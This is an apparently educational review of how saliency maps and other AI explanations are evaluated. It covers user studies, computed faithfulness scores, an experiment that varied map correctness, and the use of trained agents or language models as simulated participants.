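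| What people had to do | Effect of saliency maps |
|---|---|
| Detect that the AI relies on a wrong feature | Mostly helpful |
| Learn how the AI tells two similar categories apart | Helpful in both studies |
| Learn why the AI confuses two similar categories | Not helpful |
| Label everyday pictures | No convincing benefit |
| Label difficult or specialist pictures | Rarely helpful |
| Learn to label pictures, with maps as feedback | Helpful |

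Müller argues that maps help when a task depends on knowing where the important features are. This fits the husky classifier, whose mistake can be located in the image. It also fits the foxes in Colin, Fel and colleagues' experiment, where the network used similar areas of both species, so knowing the areas would reveal little about how it told them apart.

The effect also depends on whether the AI is right. Maps usually helped people judge the AI more when its prediction was wrong, but helped them judge the picture only when the prediction was correct. Suppose the husky classifier labels a husky "wolf" and a map highlights the snow. The map gives useful information to someone predicting the classifier's label but distracts someone trying to identify the animal. Müller describes a medical example in which maps helped doctors find a disease that was present but also led them to diagnose it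 in healthy patients.

A good result on one kind of task therefore can't substitute for testing the other. The evidence for this contrast is still indirect. Only four of the 68 studies combined both kinds of task, so most of the comparison is between different people looking at different pictures, and only about half of the studies reported statistical tests.

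## Can computed scores or simulated users replace participants?

Studies with people are slow and expensive. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three saliency methods on one network with 175 participants, who were each paid £6 for about half an hour of work. A program can calculate deletion scores for the same maps without participants, so developers mostly judge explanations by computed scores. Some researchers have also begun to simulate participants. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in 24,560 settings with a language model in the participant's place, at a total cost of about $7.

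### The assumption behind computed scores

Researchers use many of these scores to measure faithfulness, assuming that a more faithful explanation helps people understand the classifier better. Besides the problem of what to fill deleted pixels with, the scores can be inconsistent from one map to the next. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied reliability measures from psychological testing to such scores and concluded that rankings of saliency methods based on them can be untrustworthy.

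Even a perfect measure of faithfulness might not predict understanding, because people may not notice a small error in a map or may learn enough from one that is mostly right. Colin, Fel and colleagues found that faithfulness scores barely predicted which maps helped people. But maps from different methods also differ in sharpness and detail, so their comparison can't isolate the effect of faithfulness.

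*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments that compared correct explanations with deliberately wrong ones. In one, by Morrison and colleagues, wrong explanations made people worse at identifying birds with an AI's help. But these experiments measured how well people did the task with the AI, so the wrong explanations may have changed how much people relied on the AI without changing what they understood about it.

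### Changing only the faithfulness

Baer and colleagues therefore varied faithfulness directly in an experiment with 200 people. They used plots of artificial measurements over time instead of photos, because people can often recognise what a photo shows without using the explanation.

Each plot showed a line of 200 points that moved up and down at random. The researchers added a peak or a valley 30 points long, and a simulated AI answered "Class A" for a peak and "Class B" for a valley. The random movements were about as large as the added ones, so people needed a heat map to find the part that mattered. The map marked that part but didn't show whether the line rose or fell there, so it couldn't reveal the answer, even though people also saw it during the test.

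The researchers had written the AI's rule themselves, so they knew what a correct map would highlight. One group saw maps centred on the added peak or valley. For the other groups, the researchers shifted the highlighted stretch sideways so that it overlapped the correct part by 85%, 70% or 55%. The maps looked equally convincing in all four groups.

Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without. They also described the pattern they thought the AI used. Guessing would give 50% correct predictions.

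| Correctness of the maps | Mean correct predictions (%) | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0 | 23.7 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5 | 17.9 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4 | 13.1 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5 | 12.5 | 2 of 48 |

For each comparison, the researchers tested whether accuracy had fallen and whether they could rule out a fall of 10 percentage points, or two extra mistakes in 20 predictions. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. They found no further fall between 70% and 55%, and could rule out a 10-point fall.

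The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower with the 85% maps, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. The true effect could be zero, or larger than the 10 points the researchers considered important. Given how much people's scores varied, a new study would need about 125 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 6.6 points.

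Baer and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that people can tolerate some error in a map up to a threshold, somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, where the map stops being useful. A steady decline that stops at chance is a simpler explanation and fits the data equally well. Accuracy fell by similar amounts from 100% to 85% correctness and from 85% to 70%, where it was so close to chance that it had little room to fall further. Researchers would need to test more levels between 100% and 70% to distinguish the two explanations.

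### Some people learned and others did not

Of the 51 people who saw fully correct maps, 23 predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, while many of the others scored close to chance. With maps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 75% right. Less correct maps therefore reduced the number of people who worked out what to do, rather than making everybody slightly worse. Few users may be right about two-thirds of the time, even though a developer might expect that from an average of 69%.

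It isn't clear why so many people failed with a perfect map. The map showed where the evidence was, but people still had to work out what about that part of the line mattered. Some seem to have considered only the colours, since between one and nine people in each group described the heat map but no feature of the line beneath it.

Good predictions also didn't guarantee a correct description. Of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct maps, only 12 named the right rule, while 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. Of the 14 people who named the right rule with fully correct maps, 12 predicted well. With 85% maps, only 8 of the 17 who named the right rule predicted well.

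Two coders marked the descriptions independently, with a kappa of .745, so disagreement between them is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the coders accepted any answer that mentioned local peaks or troughs, and an abstract pattern is hard to put into words. Some of the nine may have learned which shape under the highlighted area went with which class without being able to describe it. Others may have had a wrong rule that often gave the right answer.

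### When self-ratings tracked performance

Participants also rated five statements adapted from Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale. Of those shown fully correct maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 37% of those shown maps that were 55% correct, although that group barely did better than guessing.

Ratings correlated with accuracy only in the group with fully correct maps, where the correlations ranged from .28 to .43 depending on the statement. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. Baer and colleagues suggest that self-ratings may be least informative in the cases that matter most, when an explanation is faulty or a person hasn't understood it.

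The two groups with the worst maps are weak evidence for this. If everyone guesses on 20 questions, luck alone produces a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.112

or 11.2 percentage points. The actual figures were 13.1 and 12.5, so most of the variation in these groups was probably luck, and no rating can predict luck. The group with 85% maps is more informative, because its scores varied more than guessing would produce and most of its ratings still failed to track them.

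### What carries over to images

The lesson that a faithful explanation isn't enough for understanding should also hold for images. A saliency map on a photo also shows where the evidence is and leaves the viewer to work out what it is. If many people fail when the rule is "peak or valley", there is no reason to expect a perfectly faithful saliency map of a fox photo to be enough.

The percentages from the line plots don't carry over to photos. A map that covers 70% of a husky's head still looks like a map of the head, because people know what a head is and fill in the rest. Participants had no comparable knowledge to help them read the line plots, so people may tolerate more error in maps of photos. But familiarity can also mislead people, as when a viewer mistakes highlighted snow around a husky's legs for the legs.

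The simulated AI also never made a mistake, so a map that was right about the AI was also right about the task. A faithful map of the husky classifier would be wrong about how to identify wolves. Baer and colleagues propose varying these two kinds of accuracy separately, which would show whether people recognise flawed reasoning when an explanation reveals it.

A developer also cannot place a real saliency method on this scale, because "85% correct" means overlap with a region that the researchers placed themselves. A deletion score measures something else, and nobody knows which deletion score would correspond to 85%.

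### Three saliency methods on photos

Kares and colleagues tested ordinary saliency maps on photos and compared computed scores with self-reports and objective tasks. They analysed answers from 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology. Each person saw maps from only one method (Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME). The network was ResNet-50, and the photos came from 12 randomly chosen ImageNet categories.

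For each category, participants studied three photos with their maps. They then estimated what percentage of photos in that category the network would label correctly, a test of system-level understanding, and predicted which of six more photos it would get right, a test of instance-level understanding. The table gives some of the results. The best value in a row is in bold if the researchers found a significant difference or, for computed scores, if one method scored best.

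| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1–5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error when estimating accuracy (percentage points) | **18.1** | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions (%) | **37** | 39 | 40 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | **0.069** | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | **0.901** | 0.850 | 0.874 |
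| Share of the map inside the object's box | 0.39 | **0.44** | 0.41 |

The methods did not differ in satisfaction or trust. Grad-CAM came first on the objective tasks, although its lead over Guided Backpropagation in predicting single photos was not significant. Guided Backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven computed scores, including deletion.

Counting wins is a poor way to choose the best method because the result depends on which scores a researcher includes. Even two faithfulness scores, deletion and insertion, give conflicting results here. The human result also has a weakness, because the maps were displayed differently. Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clearly visible photo, while the photo was faint behind the LIME maps and missing behind the Guided Backpropagation maps. Although every map appeared below its original photo, only Grad-CAM saved people the effort of matching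 the two.

None of the groups did well, with error rates of 37% to 40%. Kares and colleagues describe this as slightly better than chance, but 50% is the right comparison only if the network was wrong about half of the photos. ResNet-50 labels roughly three-quarters of ImageNet photos correctly. If that also held for the test photos, a person who answered "correct" every time would be wrong only about 25% of the time. Before the test, 96% of participants had agreed that they understood how to use the maps to evaluate a classifier.

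The researchers also checked whether people estimated accuracy better for categories whose maps had better scores. Better (lower) deletion scores went with better estimates for two of the methods, as did maps that fell mostly inside the object's box. Several other associations were in the opposite direction. With LIME, for example, better insertion scores went with worse estimates.

These associations rest on 12 categories, seven scores and three methods, so a few would probably appear by chance. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between categories, so its p-values are too low. If people tend to expect high accuracy, they will estimate accuracy well for easy categories regardless of the map, and easy categories may also have tidier maps.

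Using the box score in place of a human study would be especially risky, because a faithful map gets a low score when the classifier relies on the background, and these are the maps people most need to see.

Scores like these also compare saliency maps only with one another. Müller found that other kinds of explanation usually helped people more than saliency maps did in studies that compared them. A developer who picks the map with the best deletion score would not find out that examples might have worked better.

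### Training a program to take the participant's place

A simulated participant gets closer to the question of usefulness, because it has to do something with the explanation. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, train a machine-learning model, which they call an agent, to do the task that participants would do. The method has three steps:

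1. Create many examples of what a participant would see, such as an input with its explanation, and pair each with the correct answer. In forward simulation, the correct answer is the classifier's output.
2. Train the agent on some of these examples.
3. Test it on the rest, and compare its accuracy with that of an agent trained without explanations.

If an explanation raises a simulated user's accuracy, it contains information useful for the task. Chen and colleagues tested this on tables of data rather than images. They compared simulated users with people on three tasks: predicting an AI's output, judging whether raising one attribute would raise the output, and detecting whether somebody had filled gaps in the training data with an average value. The results for people on the first task came from Hase and Bansal's earlier experiment. The other two tasks had 20 people for each kind of explanation.

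| Task | Explanation | Agent (% correct) | People (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100 | 81.9 |
| | Anchors | 93.7 | 75.8 |
| | None | 88.7 | 70.7 |
| Judge the effect of a change | LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 |
| | SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 |
| | GAM | 63.5 | 45.7 |
| | None | 60.3 | 48.6 |
| Detect the filled gaps | SHAP | 100 | 67.4 |
| | GAM | 100 | 64.4 |
| | LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 |
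| | None | 67.3 | 40.7 |

(Anchors gives a rule that is sufficient for the output, and a GAM is a model simple enough to show the effect of each attribute separately.)

Where the agents' scores were far apart, people's scores differed in the same direction. The agents' scores also showed that an explanation's usefulness depends on the task. LIME was the best explanation for judging the effect of a change but a poor one for detecting filled gaps. A deletion score can't capture this difference because it is the same for every task.

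Small differences in the agent's accuracy did not reliably predict differences in people's. On the second task, SHAP raised the agent's accuracy by almost five points, but people with SHAP scored seven points lower than people without any explanation, a difference that was not significant. With LIME, the agent reached almost 100% accuracy, while people reached only 69%. Chen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to consider only large, statistically significant differences and never to treat an agent's accuracy as a prediction of people's.

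An agent's success shows only that the explanations contain the information, which people may still miss, as they did with the Grad-CAM maps in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study. Failure after plenty of training is more informative, since people are unlikely to find a pattern that the agent couldn't find in thousands of examples. But this isn't certain for images, because a person recognises snow at once and knows that it has nothing to do with being a wolf, while an agent trained from scratch has no such knowledge.

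*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* concludes that replacing people with simulated users is not yet realistic, because cognitive biases also affect people's decisions. It recommends modelling human thinking more closely. CoAX moves in this direction by simulating people's memory and strategies.

### Language models as participants

A language model needs no training for the task, because a researcher can give it the same instructions that people receive. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) repeated a user study of counterfactual and causal explanations, replacing the participants with seven language models. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but how closely they matched people depended on the model, whether it had access to its earlier answers, and how much its output varied.

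In ConSim, a language model simulates a participant in a forward simulation task. The model receives a description of a text classifier's task and examples with the classifier's labels and, in some conditions, explanations. It then predicts the classifier's labels for new texts, which come without explanations. Poché and colleagues found that the rankings of explanation methods were consistent across datasets and simulators. They say that these simulators don't replace studies with people, but offer them as an approximation that can justify paying for such a study.

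*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) repeats and extends this work and finds that the simulators can bypass the explanations. The experiments used six collections of texts, including film reviews and short biographies, and four language models: Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each experiment had 20 texts to learn from and 20 to predict. The classifier had mislabelled half of the 40 texts, so a simulator that always gave the true label should score about 50%.

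In one condition, the simulator saw only the task description and the names of the labels. It had no examples of the classifier's behaviour and no explanations, yet with several collections it predicted more than 70% of the classifier's labels. To reach 70%, it must have agreed with at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

The likely reason is that the simulator labelled the texts itself and was misled by the same ones as the classifier. In the notation of the first section, it gave its own label, *h*, which happened to resemble *f*. This could also happen in a study with people. If half of the classifier's labels are right and half are wrong, a participant who projects will score 50% only if they know the true labels. One who makes the same mistakes as the classifier will score higher.

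Adding explanations slightly improved the predictions of three of the four simulators and worsened Llama's. The content of the explanations often made little difference. For one set of biographies, one method explained the label "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another showed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against it, but the simulator's average score was .712 with either method. On film reviews, its predictions almost always matched the true label, regardless of what else it had read.

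Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even when it disagreed, generally lowered the scores. Explanations made the clearest difference on a collection with easily confused labels, such as "anger" and "annoyance", where the simulator did less well without them.

Hiding the names of the labels, so that the simulator has to predict "Class 1" or "Class 2", doesn't stop it from solving the task directly if the explanation reveals what they mean. ConSim had already hidden the names, and the 2026 study tested this approach with a deliberately empty explanation that just names the predicted class, such as "surgeon" for a text labelled "Class 0". This explanation reveals nothing about how the classifier decides, yet it beat every genuine explanation method. With that information, the simulator could go back to labelling the texts itself.

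The tests used only text, and the simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models may behave differently. They might follow explanations better, but they would also label the texts better without them. The small gains don't prove that the simulators did not use the explanations, which may have contained little useful information.

People also tend to answer with their own label, so a simulator that does this is arguably realistic in that respect. To be a useful stand-in, it also has to reproduce the shift in people's predictions when they see some explanations, such as Yang and colleagues' saliency maps. Researchers should therefore compare the change an explanation produces in the simulator's predictions with the change it produces in people's, because two groups can have the same average accuracy and respond to explanations quite differently.

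### Stand-ins that can look at pictures

For an image classifier, the simulated user would have to be a vision-language model. There is still no direct evidence that such a model interprets a saliency map as people do, and the closest work is on charts. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) gave models the same chart-reading tests that people had taken, asked each model every question ten times, and compared the models' pattern of errors with people's. This is a stricter test than comparing overall accuracy, because a model and a person can both get 70% right while failing on different questions.

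The same approach would work for saliency maps. A researcher could give a vision-language model the photos and maps from Colin, Fel and colleagues' experiment, where Grad-CAM helped people with huskies but no method helped with foxes. A good stand-in should show the same contrast and do worse on the photos that people found difficult. The researcher should also test the model without maps and with placebo maps, to check that any improvement comes from what the real maps contain.

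The husky photos would be a poor test on their own. The snow example appears in so many papers and tutorials that a model's training data probably includes it, and the model might answer "snow" without using the map. New pictures with an unfamiliar planted cue, like Peeky and Stretchy's colours, would avoid this.

### Simulation as a screening step

Simulation is easier to justify as a way to decide what to test on people. Suppose a team has ten explanation methods and wants 30 people per group. Testing all ten against an output-only baseline would take 330 people. If agents show that only two methods contain much useful information, the team could test those two, the baseline and one rejected method, which takes 120 people. The rejected method serves as a check. If it helps people as much as the other two, the screening doesn't work for this task.

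Chen and colleagues also recommend that researchers consider faithfulness when they choose which explanations to test. An agent can't replace this check, because an explanation that reveals the classifier's output will score very well with the agent whether or not it reflects how the classifier decides.

However, an agent can help detect such giveaways if the researcher trains it on the explanations without the pictures. If it can predict the classifier's labels, participants may be able to do the same. A simulated participant that always gives the true label is just as easy to run, and its score shows how well people could do on the chosen photos by projection alone. Researchers can run both checks before recruiting anyone, and neither requires the simulation to reproduce human reasoning.
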